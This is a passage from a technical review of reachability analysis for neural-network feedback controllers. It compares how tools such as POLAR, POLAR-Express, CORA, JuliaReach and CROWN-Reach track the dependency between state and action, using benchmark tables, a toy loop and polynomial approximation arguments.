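The polynomial part is exact in every row, but the sets eventually grow because of the remainder. The toy loop exaggerates this growth because its inputs always straddle the kink, which adds large new errors in every step, and because the controller removes half of the state at once. With a smooth network and smaller corrections, the remainder starts tiny and grows by a smaller factor per step.

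Huang and colleagues warn that an exploding remainder reduces a Taylor model to interval analysis. The polynomial still relates the action to the state, but the remainder is too wide for that relation to help.

### What each technique contributes

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the two techniques by switching them on and off for a quadrotor with 12 state coordinates and three actions. The controller is a sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. It updates its actions every 0.1 seconds, and the analysis covers 50 control steps. The three positions and three velocities start anywhere within a given radius of zero, while the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The task is to prove that the altitude ends up between 0.94 and 1.06.

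The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after the last step, in thousandths. A dash means the analysis could not complete all 50 steps.

| Initial radius | Order | Neither | Bernstein only | Symbolic only | Both | Time with both (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 231 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 251 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 270 |
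| 0.1 | 2 | – | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 289 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 287 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 304 |
| 0.2 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 394 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 396 |
| 0.4 | 2 or 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37 | 1,271 |

Symbolic remainders help more than Bernstein polynomials. Wherever the plain version finishes, symbolic remainders reduce the width by a factor of about five to eight, while Bernstein polynomials alone reduce it by only 4% to 13%, less than the paper's description of a significant improvement suggests. Bernstein polynomials matter most where the analysis is close to failing. At radius 0.1 and order 2, adding them is enough to complete all 50 steps, and at radius 0.4 the analysis needs both techniques.

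POLAR rarely picks the Bernstein polynomial for this network. The 50 steps involve 9,600 neuron evaluations, and with both techniques on, at most 5% of them use Bernstein polynomials. In four of the settings, none do. Huang and colleagues explain that the Taylor and Bernstein approximations are similarly accurate on short intervals, but the Taylor expansion has a tighter error formula. Bernstein polynomials become more useful as the intervals widen. At radius 0.4, POLAR chose them for about 312 evaluations (3.25%), and the run failed without them.

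The extra calculations also save time when the sets are large, because tighter sets make later steps easier to compute. At radius 0.2 and order 4, the plain version took 761 seconds and the full version took 396.

All four versions write the state and the action as polynomials in the initial state, so the experiment measures how much keeping the remainder small matters, not the benefit of using that relation. It covers one plant and one sigmoid network, so it does not test the ReLU rule.

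The remainder grows faster than the radius of the initial set. At order 4 with both techniques, doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 triples the remainder, and doubling it again multiplies the remainder by about four. The last doubling, from 0.2 to 0.4, multiplies it by 46, to a width of 0.037, which is almost a third of the width of the permitted altitude range. Computing time rises from 270 to 1,271 seconds over the same range of radii, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of polynomial terms needed to track the dependencies in a wide set.

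Network size was less of an obstacle. In separate runs at a radius of 0.05, with two to five hidden layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer, POLAR proved the requirement every time, and its runtime grew moderately.

### POLAR-Express

Wang and colleagues developed POLAR into POLAR-Express. The basic method is the same, and for networks without ReLU, the single-threaded version is identical to POLAR.

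For ReLU networks, the new version first checks whether each neuron's input can change sign. If it cannot, the neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero, and the Taylor model needs no remainder. The tool computes a Bernstein polynomial only for the other neurons, and takes the remainder from p(0) instead of from samples. Huang and colleagues had already introduced the p(0) rule in their 2022 competition entry. On a problem with three state coordinates and a ReLU network of three hidden layers, each with 100 neurons, the changes cut the runtime from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and made the sets tighter.

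POLAR-Express can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel, since they don't depend on each other. For the 12-state quadrotor, the network analysis took 809 seconds with one thread and 317 with twelve. The plant analysis took about 200 seconds either way. On small problems, managing the threads takes longer than the computation itself. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, multithreading raised the time from 0.09 to 0.54 seconds.

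The third addition lets POLAR-Express pass Taylor models through calculations between the plant and the network. Many controllers rescale the measurements or clip the output, and some follow rules such as "if the distance is below a limit, use this formula". A condition such as a distance limit applies only to part of the state set, and a Taylor model cannot in general represent that part exactly, so the tool shrinks the domain of the variables to exclude values for which the condition cannot hold. With this extension, it took 13.1 seconds to verify 30 control steps of a quadrotor whose network chooses from a fixed list of actions.

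## Tool comparisons and what they show about the lost dependency

The experiments so far mostly come from papers that introduced one method and tested it against a few others. When Wang and colleagues presented POLAR-Express, they asked more broadly whether tracking how states depend on each other over several control steps matters when the controller is a neural network. Research on conventional controllers had long dealt with this tracking, but its importance for neural controllers was less clear. To find out, they ran seven tools on the same problems.

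### The POLAR-Express study

Most of the test set comes from six small plants with two to four state coordinates each. Each plant comes with four networks that differ in their activation functions, which gives 24 cases. The other five cases are the mountain car, adaptive cruise control, spacecraft docking, attitude control of a rotating body and the 12-state quadrotor. Only three tools could handle a thirtieth problem, a quadrotor whose network chooses from a fixed list of actions.

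In most cases, the task is to prove that the plant is in a target set after a given number of control steps. A tool can also disprove this if the last set it computes misses the target completely.

All tools ran on a computer with a six-core 2.2 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory, and α,β-CROWN also used a small graphics card. A run ended when the tool settled whether the property held, reported an error or ran out of memory. Wang and colleagues tuned each tool for each problem, aiming for sets of similar size so that they could compare runtimes. If a tool could not solve a problem, they reported its result with the best settings they found.

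They sort the tools into functional methods, which enclose the state as a function of the initial state, and range methods, which enclose only the set of states. Counting the entries in their results gives the following totals for the 29 cases:

| Tool | Class | Cases run | Proved | Disproved | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | functional | 29 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Verisig 2.0 | functional | 17 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
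| CORA | range | 28 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| JuliaReach | range | 28 | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| RINO | range | 17 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | range | 29 | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| NNV | range | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The last column includes crashes. Verisig 2.0 and RINO ran fewer cases because they need differentiable activation functions, which rules out ReLU. Whenever two tools returned a verdict on the same case, the verdicts matched.

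### The decoupled baseline

The combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* is a decoupled analysis, in which Flow* receives only the network's output range. Both tools are strong on their own, but together they proved none of the properties. They disproved two, where even the oversized reachable set missed the target. On the thirtieth problem, the combination still had no answer after 10,854 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 proved the property in 961 seconds and POLAR-Express proved it in 13.

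The baseline was also slow. On the first small plant with a ReLU network, it took 230 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for POLAR-Express on a single thread. For cruise control, the times were 1,806 and 4.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN itself is fast. They attribute the delay to large over-approximation in one control step, which slows the plant analysis in every later step.

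That is probably not the whole reason. In the two cases the baseline disproved, its sets were still small enough to miss the target, yet ten control steps took 140 and 161 seconds. A fixed overhead for each call to the network verifier could explain this, but the study gives only the baseline's total runtime.

The gap between 2 and 29 decided cases cannot be attributed solely to the lost dependency between state and action. The baseline is a pure range method, so it also cuts the link between the current state and the initial state at every control step, which introduces the wrapping effect.

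JuliaReach helps separate the two losses. Like the baseline, it passes the actions to the plant analysis without their link to the state, but it keeps the state's Taylor model from one control step to the next. On the 28 cases JuliaReach ran, it decided 18, the baseline decided 2 and POLAR-Express decided all 28. If only the link between state and action mattered, JuliaReach should have done about as badly as the baseline. Much of the baseline's failure therefore probably comes from how it stores the state set, although the two programs also differ in their network analysis and plant solver.

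In the remaining ten cases, the link between state and action may also matter. The two decoupled baselines in the Reach-LP paper and the face-by-face comparison by Jafarpour and colleagues are better evidence of the effect of that link alone, because they change fewer things at once.

### Range methods that keep a relation

CORA is in the range class yet decided 25 of 28 cases, which seems to contradict the idea that tracking dependencies matters. But its polynomial zonotopes are polynomials too. Wang and colleagues exclude them from the functional class because their variables are not those of the function that maps each initial state to a later state, so an engineer cannot insert an initial state into the formula to find the later state.

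This distinction is real, but the feedback can cancel the plant's motion without it. Within a control step, it is enough that the state and the action share variables, whatever those variables stand for. Suppose that after one step of the toy loop, a program describes the state as x = 0.5t, where t is a new variable with no link to the initial state. The controller's action is −0.25t and the next state is 0.25t, which is exact. (With several coordinates, introducing new variables can also break links between them, and the set then grows through wrapping.)

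As the section on shared variables explained, the method of Kochdumper and colleagues, which CORA uses, keeps common generators for state and action. CORA's success is therefore evidence in favour of keeping the relation. Sorting the tools by whether the plant analysis receives such a relation gives a clearer pattern than the original classes:

| Relation between state and action | Tool | Share of cases decided |
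|---|---|---|
| Kept | POLAR-Express | 100% |
| Kept | CORA | 89% |
| Kept | Verisig 2.0 | 76% |
| Lost | JuliaReach | 64% |
| Lost | α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 7% |
| Lost | NNV | 0% |

NNV belongs in the lower group here because it loses the relation between controller outputs and plant states when it passes a nonlinear plant to CORA's solver. RINO, which decided 71% of its cases, is missing from the table. Wang and colleagues describe it as using intervals and Taylor series in time with interval coefficients, but that description doesn't show how much of the relation it keeps.

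The percentages are not all based on the same cases. On the 17 cases with smooth networks, POLAR-Express decided all 17, CORA and Verisig 2.0 decided 13 each, RINO 12, JuliaReach 10 and the baseline 2. CORA and JuliaReach both skipped the mountain car, which is one of the 17. The tools rank in the same order as they do by percentage, but the gap between Verisig 2.0 and JuliaReach is only three cases.

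The original POLAR experiments support the same conclusion. POLAR settled all 28 cases that Huang and colleagues ran. Sherlock settled all six that it could accept, ReachNN* (a later version of ReachNN) settled 20 of 25, and Verisig 2.0 settled 13 of 16. All four tools give the plant analysis a polynomial relation, though they build their polynomials in quite different ways. NNV proved none of the cases, and Huang and colleagues think this is likely because its design suits linear systems.

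### Attitude control and the quadrotor

The two hardest problems show that keeping a relation is not enough. In the attitude-control problem, a network sets three torques on a rotating body with six state coordinates, and every coordinate of the initial box is 0.01 wide. The quadrotor problem is the one from POLAR's ablation, at the largest radius. In the POLAR-Express study, the tools did as follows:

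| Tool | Attitude control | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | proved in 8.6 s | proved in 529 s |
| CORA | proved in 1.9 s | sets did not contain the simulations |
| JuliaReach | proved in 20 s | sets exploded after 25 control steps |
| RINO | proved in 121 s | division by zero |
| Verisig 2.0 | unknown | failed in the first control step, after 5 hours |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | unknown | failed after 3 control steps |
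| NNV | unknown | failed after 1 control step |

Verisig 2.0 keeps polynomials in the initial state, but on the quadrotor it got no further than the decoupled baseline. JuliaReach, which discards the relation between state and action, completed half of the 50 control steps.

The original POLAR paper attributes Verisig 2.0's failure on the quadrotor to the remainders of the network's outputs, which reached 10¹⁵ in the fourth control step. The first three steps took more than five hours. The two papers disagree on how far the tool got. On attitude control, Verisig 2.0's remainder also exploded and the tool crashed after a few steps, while POLAR finished all 30 steps in 201 seconds. NNV completed 25 steps by splitting the state space heavily, then ran out of memory.

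Verisig 2.0 and POLAR build their polynomials in a similar way, so the difference between them comes from how well they keep the remainder small, as it does in POLAR's ablation.

### Settings, timing and soundness

POLAR's developers chose the settings for all seven tools, and settings can greatly affect run time. For a sigmoid network, single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR, and both papers list the same processor. Yet the attitude-control problem took 194 seconds in the POLAR paper and 10.6 seconds in the POLAR-Express paper. Since the method was the same, something else, most likely the settings, made the analysis 18 times faster. The other tools might have improved similarly if their own developers had chosen the settings.

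Reported runtimes also depend on which run is timed. JuliaReach normally reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up. Wang and colleagues timed the first run instead, which they considered fairer to the other tools. On the small plants, the first run took 16 to 21 seconds almost regardless of the problem, and memory allocation took up the largest part of that time.

In the yearly competition, each tool's developers choose the settings. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, give results for CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and POLAR, which each team obtained on its own computer. Several differ from those of the POLAR-Express study:

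- On cruise control, NNV succeeded in 18.6 seconds and JuliaReach in less than one, whereas both gave "unknown" in the study. The two versions of the problem may differ in detail.
- On the TORA cart with the ReLU controller, CORA succeeded in 11 seconds without splitting. POLAR had to split the initial set into 36 boxes and took 502 seconds.
- On the quadrotor, POLAR took 647 seconds and CORA took 3,942. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for an initial set one hundredth as wide, and NNV could not prove it at all.

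CORA and POLAR both keep a polynomial relation between controller outputs and plant states, and which tool does better depends on the problem. The two tools that don't keep this relation both fail on the full quadrotor problem, as they did in the study.

Even among tools that lose the dependency between controller outputs and plant states, the computation needed for a proof can differ widely. For a TORA controller that holds each action for half a second, NNV needed 768 boxes and 77 minutes to prove that the cart reaches its goal, while JuliaReach needed two seconds and no splitting. POLAR took 0.14 seconds.

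Wang and colleagues also report two faults in CORA. On the fifth small plant, its simulations and reachable sets both differed from those of the other tools. On the quadrotor, its reachable sets did not cover the simulated trajectories, so they were not over-approximations.

The first fault may lie outside the set computation, because a simulation involves no sets. If CORA had read the plant or the network differently from the other tools, both results would change. Leaving out these two problems hardly affects the comparison, since CORA decided 22 of its other 23 cases. In the 2022 competition, its developers reported the quadrotor requirement as proved and plotted the reachable sets with simulations. That separate run used their own settings and does not explain the discrepancy.

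### The competition in 2025 and 2026

The competition has since moved all tools to the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 problems and five participating tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. NNV did not take part in 2026, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the verdicts of the other four had hardly changed. POLAR-Express took part in neither year.

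Of the four 2026 tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach keep a relation between state and action, and JuliaReach loses it. For cruise control, immrax uses the interconnection-based bounds. For other problems, it uses CROWN with equal upper and lower slopes and moves the faces of a polytope according to a linearised model of the loop.

The table gives the time in seconds for each proof in 2026, with the number of parts if the tool split the initial set.

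| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12 parts) | 66 (240 parts) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21 parts) |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12 parts) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 (225 parts) | 825 (72 parts) |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
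| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024 parts) | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 (split) | 135 (640 parts) | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 (25 parts) | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no entry | unknown |

All three tools also showed that the airplane and the double pendulum with the more robust controller violate their requirements. They agreed on every version of the aircraft collision-avoidance problem they had in common. For this problem, CROWN-Reach checks that the network can give only one advisory in each step, which leaves no range of outputs to combine wrongly with the states.

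immrax is not in the table because it analyses a different system. It assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the other tools hold each action until the next reading. This can reverse a verdict: with continuous feedback the single pendulum violates its requirement, although the other three tools prove it for the sampled controller. immrax succeeded on cruise control, two TORA controllers and the robust navigation controller. For attitude control, the competition report contradicts itself, with "falsified" in the table and "verified" in the text.

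No tool solved the last of the 12 problems, a pole balanced on a cart, for the full initial set. CORA solved it only with the set reduced to 40% of its width in each coordinate. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps, one every 0.02 seconds, make the analyses more conservative. They attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear speed limit. The POLAR-Express study contains three proofs for a docking problem, but with initial positions that span 2 metres per axis instead of 36 and a fixed initial velocity.

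JuliaReach solves most of these problems without keeping the relation between state and action. Losing that relation makes it split more on TORA with the ReLU controller, where it needs 240 boxes and CORA needs no splitting, and makes it fail on the quadrotor. But splitting can make up for the missing relation. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach found a proof with 72 boxes, while CORA, which kept the relation, did not find one.

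Runtimes in the competition are weak evidence of how well a tool preserves the dependency between controller outputs and plant states, because engineering changes them so much. Between 2025 and 2026, a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries cut its time on TORA with the ReLU controller from 232 to 66 seconds. CORA used polynomial zonotopes on the quadrotor in both 2022 and 2026, but its time fell from 3,942 to 33 seconds, on a different computer.

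CROWN-Reach comes closest to being the decoupled baseline with the dependency restored. Both combine a CROWN-family verifier with Flow*, but CROWN-Reach gives Flow* the controller outputs as linear functions of the plant state, instead of just their ranges. On attitude control, with the same plant and initial set, the baseline had no answer after 583 seconds, while CROWN-Reach found a proof in 3.2 seconds. On the quadrotor, the baseline failed after three control steps. CROWN-Reach completed the proof, but only after splitting the initial set into 1,024 parts.

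This pairing is still not a controlled experiment. CROWN-Reach ran three years later on a faster computer, with settings chosen by its own developers. It probably also preserves some of the link to the initial state, because it combines the linear bounds with Taylor models. To isolate the effect of the relation between state and action, someone would have to run CROWN-Reach twice on the same problems, replacing the linear bounds with their ranges in the second run and changing nothing else.

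## When keeping the relation brings little

On the double pendulum, JuliaReach found a proof after dropping the relation between state and action, while CORA kept a relation and found no proof. Keeping a relation only helps if it is accurate, and in some control loops the action depends so little on the state that there is little dependency to preserve.

### When the remainder outweighs the relation

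Suppose an analysis of the toy loop encloses the action as −x/2 with a remainder of ±ρ. On [−1, 1], the next set then has a half-width of 0.5 + ρ. Decoupled analysis with the exact output range gives 1.5, so keeping the relation gives a tighter set only if ρ is below 1. This threshold is twice the half-width of the output range, as it is in every linear loop with one state and one action whose feedback opposes the plant's motion without overshooting.

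In practice, remainders can quickly grow past such a threshold. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) ran POLAR on a plant with two state coordinates, starting from a box 0.2 wide in each. The remainder of the network's output was ±0.98 in the third control step and ±4.47 in the fourth. They conclude that most of the excess comes from approximating the network, not from the plant.

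On a wide set, each neuron's polynomial fits less well, and the product rule for Taylor models amplifies the errors from earlier steps.

Expanding a formula into a polynomial can also loosen its bounds, as multiplying out a squared sum did earlier. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) gives the example (1 + x)⁴ for x in [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic on the original form gives the exact range, which has width 5, while bounding the expanded form by nested multiplication gives a width of about 8.1. Neumaier concludes that a Taylor form can be worse than plain interval arithmetic on sufficiently wide boxes.

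A tool can guard against this by computing both bounds and intersecting them. Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018) found in *Implementation of Taylor Models in CORA 2018* that this combination was faster and more accurate in their tests than high-accuracy Taylor models alone. But the intersection is only a range, so it limits the error from a bad polynomial without restoring the relation.

Some network verifiers have a similar safeguard for each neuron. A sigmoid always outputs a number between 0 and 1, so if its polynomial enclosure is wider than the exact output range, the tool can use the range instead. Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this fallback discards the correlations between neurons, which a closed-loop analysis needs. If every neuron in the toy loop fell back to its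 range, the action would become [−0.5, 0.5] with no link to the state, and the analysis would produce the decoupled set again.

### Sharp controllers and the Taylor cap

When a controller is steep, even a moderately wide set can be too wide for keeping the relation to help much. Many controllers use a sigmoid, σ(x/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), as a soft switch, for example to blend two control modes. A smaller temperature τ makes the switch more abrupt.

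A Taylor polynomial can fail to approximate such functions because these functions have singularities in the complex plane, away from the real line. A Taylor series converges only inside a disc around its expansion point, and the disc extends only to the nearest singularity. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for all real x, but its series 1 − x² + x⁴ − … equals it only for x between −1 and 1, because the denominator is zero at i and −i, both at distance 1 from the origin.

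The soft switch has its nearest singularities at ±iπτ, where e^(−x/τ) = −1. Seen from a midpoint m on the real line, they are at distance

d = √(m² + π²τ²)

With τ = 0.25, this distance is 0.79 at m = 0 and 2.15 at m = 2. The disc is smallest at m = 0, where the controller switches. For tanh(x/τ), the singularities are half as far from the real line.

Xie and Alanwar prove that this distance, d, limits the size of the sets a Taylor expansion can handle. For a fixed error tolerance tol and a high degree N, the largest half-width it can certify is about d · tol^(1/N), which never exceeds d. A low-degree polynomial can cover a wider interval if a large error is acceptable, but raising the degree on that interval eventually increases the error.

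A Chebyshev expansion of the same degree has no such cap. It matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, more densely near the ends, whereas a Taylor expansion matches its derivatives at the midpoint. The Chebyshev expansion converges if some ellipse with its foci at the ends of the interval contains no singularity. This ellipse can be as flat as necessary, so one always fits between singularities above and below the interval, unlike the disc a Taylor expansion needs, which is as tall as it is wide. For wide intervals, the degree needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the width.

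The table gives the largest error for each of three kinds of polynomial approximation to the sigmoid with τ = 1 on [−4, 4]. The interval's half-width, 4, is larger than the distance from its center to the nearest singularities, π.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

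Bernstein polynomials have no cap either, but they converge slowly. POLAR can choose between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials for each neuron, so the cap does not limit it in the same way. At degree 4, the Bernstein error here is about a ninth of the Taylor error, which is consistent with POLAR using Bernstein polynomials more often on wide sets.

Neumaier described the same divergence in 2002, using the function 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1] as an example. The true range is about [0.476, 1.003], and plain interval arithmetic gives [0.476, 1.111]. The bounds from Taylor forms get worse as their order rises.

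### What a better polynomial changes in a closed loop

To find out how much this matters in practice, Xie and Alanwar ran the same polynomial-zonotope analysis twice, changing only the polynomial that replaces each nonlinear function. This isolates the polynomial's effect much better than comparing separate tools. Both versions used polynomials of degree 4, and the results apply to discrete-time plant models.

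Replacing the Taylor version with the Chebyshev version changed the results of two safety problems from "unknown" to "proved". One plant is an oscillator with damping of the form 1/(1 + x²), and the other has a soft switch with τ = 0.25 in its damping. Both coordinates had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. The Taylor version failed at step 17 on the first plant and step 21 on the second. Both versions succeeded when the initial sets were a little over half as wide. Neither plant has a neural controller, so these cases show the effect of a sharp nonlinearity, not of a network.

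For neural controllers, the benefit appeared only far beyond the usual test conditions. On TORA, cruise control and a small two-state problem, the Chebyshev and Taylor versions both proved the published requirements, and their sets agreed to eight digits. Xie and Alanwar then widened the initial sets until each version failed. The table gives the largest width the Chebyshev version could handle divided by the largest width the Taylor version could handle.

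| System | Ratio |
|---|---|
| TORA, tanh network | 1.67 |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 1.34 |
| Oscillator with 1/(1 + x²) damping | 1.11 to 1.22 |
| Soft switch in the damping | 1.09 to 1.16 |
| Pendulum | 1.07 to 1.16 |
| Cruise control, tanh network | 1.05 |
| Planetary orbit | 1.02 |
| Closed loop with a ReLU network | 1.00 |
| Plants with polynomial equations | 1.00 |

On TORA with the sigmoid network, the Taylor version worked on sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version on sets up to 102 times that width. Few engineers would need to verify sets that large without splitting them.

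The mathematics explains some of the cases where the two versions perform equally well. A polynomial plant needs no approximation, so both versions do the same calculations. Sines and exponentials have no singularities at any finite distance, and in theory the gain for them is at most a factor of two. ReLU has a kink on the real line, so neither type of polynomial converges quickly to it.

Splitting the initial set also recovers much of the difference between the Taylor and Chebyshev versions. On the damped oscillator, the Taylor version needed only two parts to cover an initial set just below the Chebyshev limit. On the plant with the soft switch, both versions failed at about the same width at degree 8 and above, although the true sets stayed small and eventually shrank to a point. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the remainder box, which the program refits at every step. A better polynomial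 adds less to the box but does not stop it from growing.

### When the action really does vary at a fixed state

With measurement noise, the controller responds to a reading y = x + e, so the same state x can produce different actions. A correct analysis has to include all of them.

In the toy loop, a reading error e makes the next state x/2 − e/2. With an error of up to 0.1, as in the Reach-LP example, the true next set is [−0.55, 0.55] instead of [−0.5, 0.5]. The system can actually reach the extra 0.05 at each end, so any method that removed it would be unsound. Decoupled analysis gives [−1.55, 1.55], because it lets the action lie anywhere in [−0.55, 0.55] regardless of the state. Almost all of the widening beyond [−0.5, 0.5] still comes from the lost relation.

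More generally, let r be the half-width of the current set and ε the largest reading error. The true next half-width is (r + ε)/2, while decoupled analysis gives (3r + ε)/2. If ε is a tenth of r, the decoupled set is 2.8 times too wide. If ε is ten times r, the factor falls to 1.2, so keeping the relation narrows the set only slightly. But in this loop the true half-width approaches ε over many steps, and at that width decoupled analysis still makes the next set twice as wide as the true one.

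In Reach-LP, Everett and colleagues keep the existing part of the relation and treat only the error as independent. This is correct when the error enters, but one step later the error is part of the state, and the controller responds to it. In the toy loop, this feedback then halves the error's contribution at every step. An analysis loses this effect if it stores the error in an ordinary interval, as DiffReach and POLAR do with their remainders. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this loss for plant disturbances by giving each step's disturbance its own variable, which stays in the computation for the rest of the horizon.

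Whether errors in different steps are independent depends on the sensor. Suppose the controller is u = −1.5y, which overshoots, so x+ = −0.5x − 1.5e. If the error e can take any value in [−0.1, 0.1] at each step, the true sets approach [−0.3, 0.3]. If the sensor is miscalibrated and e stays constant, the state settles at −e, so the sets approach [−0.1, 0.1]. Using a new error variable for every reading would give [−0.3, 0.3] in the second case too, which is three times too wide.

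At the other extreme, nothing may be known about the noise. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that each reading is then consistent with any state. A controller that responds to these readings could output any of its actions at any state, so decoupled analysis would add no impossible state-action pairs. The paper avoids this by assuming a limit on the noise that holds with a known probability, which makes its guarantee probabilistic.

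### Controllers that use one action per cell

If the controller outputs the same action throughout a region, that action alone describes the relation there, so decoupled analysis represents the controller exactly. The mountain car came close to this because its network output a single action in almost every cell.

Tian and colleagues build controllers that have this property by design. They insert an abstraction layer between the network's input and its first hidden layer. It divides each state coordinate into equal intervals and replaces the coordinate's value with the two ends of the interval it falls in. With intervals 0.1 wide, for example, it turns the state (0.35, 0.25) into the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The rest of the network receives the same input for all states in a cell, so it produces the same action for them. The layer's weights stay fixed during training, and existing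 training algorithms need no other changes.

Their tool, BBReach, then does the following in each control step:

1. Cut the current boxes along the boundaries of the cells.
2. Run the network once for each piece to get its action.
3. Enclose the plant's motion under that constant action.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes if the result is not much larger than the boxes themselves.

BBReach does not need to bound the network's output, so the activation functions and the number of layers do not matter. The evaluation covered seven tasks with two to six state coordinates and four networks per task, 28 cases in all. BBReach verified all 28, POLAR verified 24, ReachNN* verified 13, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it could accept.

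The other tools analysed conventional networks of the same size, without the extra layer. The result therefore shows that designing a controller for verification can make the proof easier, but not that BBReach would do better on an existing controller, which it could not analyse.

The runtimes show where this approach helps most. The table gives times in seconds, with BBReach on a single core.

| Problem and network | BBReach | POLAR |
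|---|---|---|
| TORA, tanh, 3 layers of 20 | 133 | 45 |
| TORA, ReLU, 4 layers of 100 | 128 | 53 |
| Cruise control, tanh, 3 layers of 20 | 15.4 | 84 |
| Cruise control, tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 15.2 | 677 |

A larger network hardly affects BBReach's runtime, because running a network once takes almost no time and BBReach spends most of its runtime on the plant. Tian and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 182 times over POLAR, but those runs used 20 cores for BBReach and one for POLAR.

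### What the cells cost

A variant of the toy loop divides [−1, 1] into cells 0.1 wide, and its controller outputs minus half the midpoint of the current cell. In the outermost cell, [0.9, 1], it outputs −0.475, so the next states lie in [0.425, 0.525]. Analysing this loop cell by cell gives its exact next set, [−0.525, 0.525]. With the original controller, the same cells would give [−0.55, 0.55], although the true set is [−0.5, 0.5].

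The analysis is now exact, but the loop performs slightly worse, because some of what used to be analysis error is now real motion. Within a cell, all states receive the same action and move by the same amount, so the controller no longer draws them together. The state also no longer settles at zero. A state of 0.01 moves to −0.015, then back to 0.01, and keeps alternating.

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, networks with the extra layer earned nearly the same cumulative reward as conventional ones over five training runs per case. Training took at most about eight seconds longer. But a similar reward does not rule out small oscillations near the target, and frequent jumps in the action would harm some physical systems.

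The number of cells is the larger concern. Finer cells follow the ideal control more closely but take longer to analyse, and without the merging step the number of boxes grew rapidly. The tests were favourable in this respect because in five of the seven tasks the initial box was no wider than one cell in any coordinate. In the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state coordinates, a set that crosses only one boundary in each coordinate is split into 4,096 pieces.

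### What the relation costs

A polynomial relation avoids these cells but needs many terms. A Taylor model of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms, and Neumaier notes that memory and computing time both grow in proportion to this number. With four state coordinates and degree 4, each coordinate needs up to 70 terms, whereas a box stores two numbers per coordinate.

Noise makes the difference much larger. Tracking one reading error per step for 20 steps adds 20 variables, which raises the limit on the number of polynomial terms from 70 to 20,475. A linear relation in the same 24 variables needs 25 terms. It therefore makes sense to describe the effect of the initial state with a polynomial and the effect of noise with linear terms. Polynomial zonotopes allow this because their independent factors appear only linearly.

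Whether the extra terms are worth keeping also depends on the horizon. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of the state in each step, so x+ = x − 0.1x. Decoupled analysis multiplies the width by 1.1 instead of 0.9, which makes the set 1.2 times its true width after one step and 1.8 times after three. A proof with some safety margin might still succeed. After ten steps the factor is 7.4, so the relation matters even though the feedback is weak.

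The analysis can also start with a relation that takes little compute and refine it only where a proof fails. CLIPPER, the method of Akinwande and colleagues, first encloses each nonlinear plant function between two linear ones and uses CROWN-style bounds for the network. If these bounds do not prove or disprove the property, it splits the range of a state coordinate or the input range of a neuron and tightens the bounds on each part. The variables stay shared across all control steps, so the splits preserve the relation. Memory use still grows with the horizon, as in any analysis of several steps at once.
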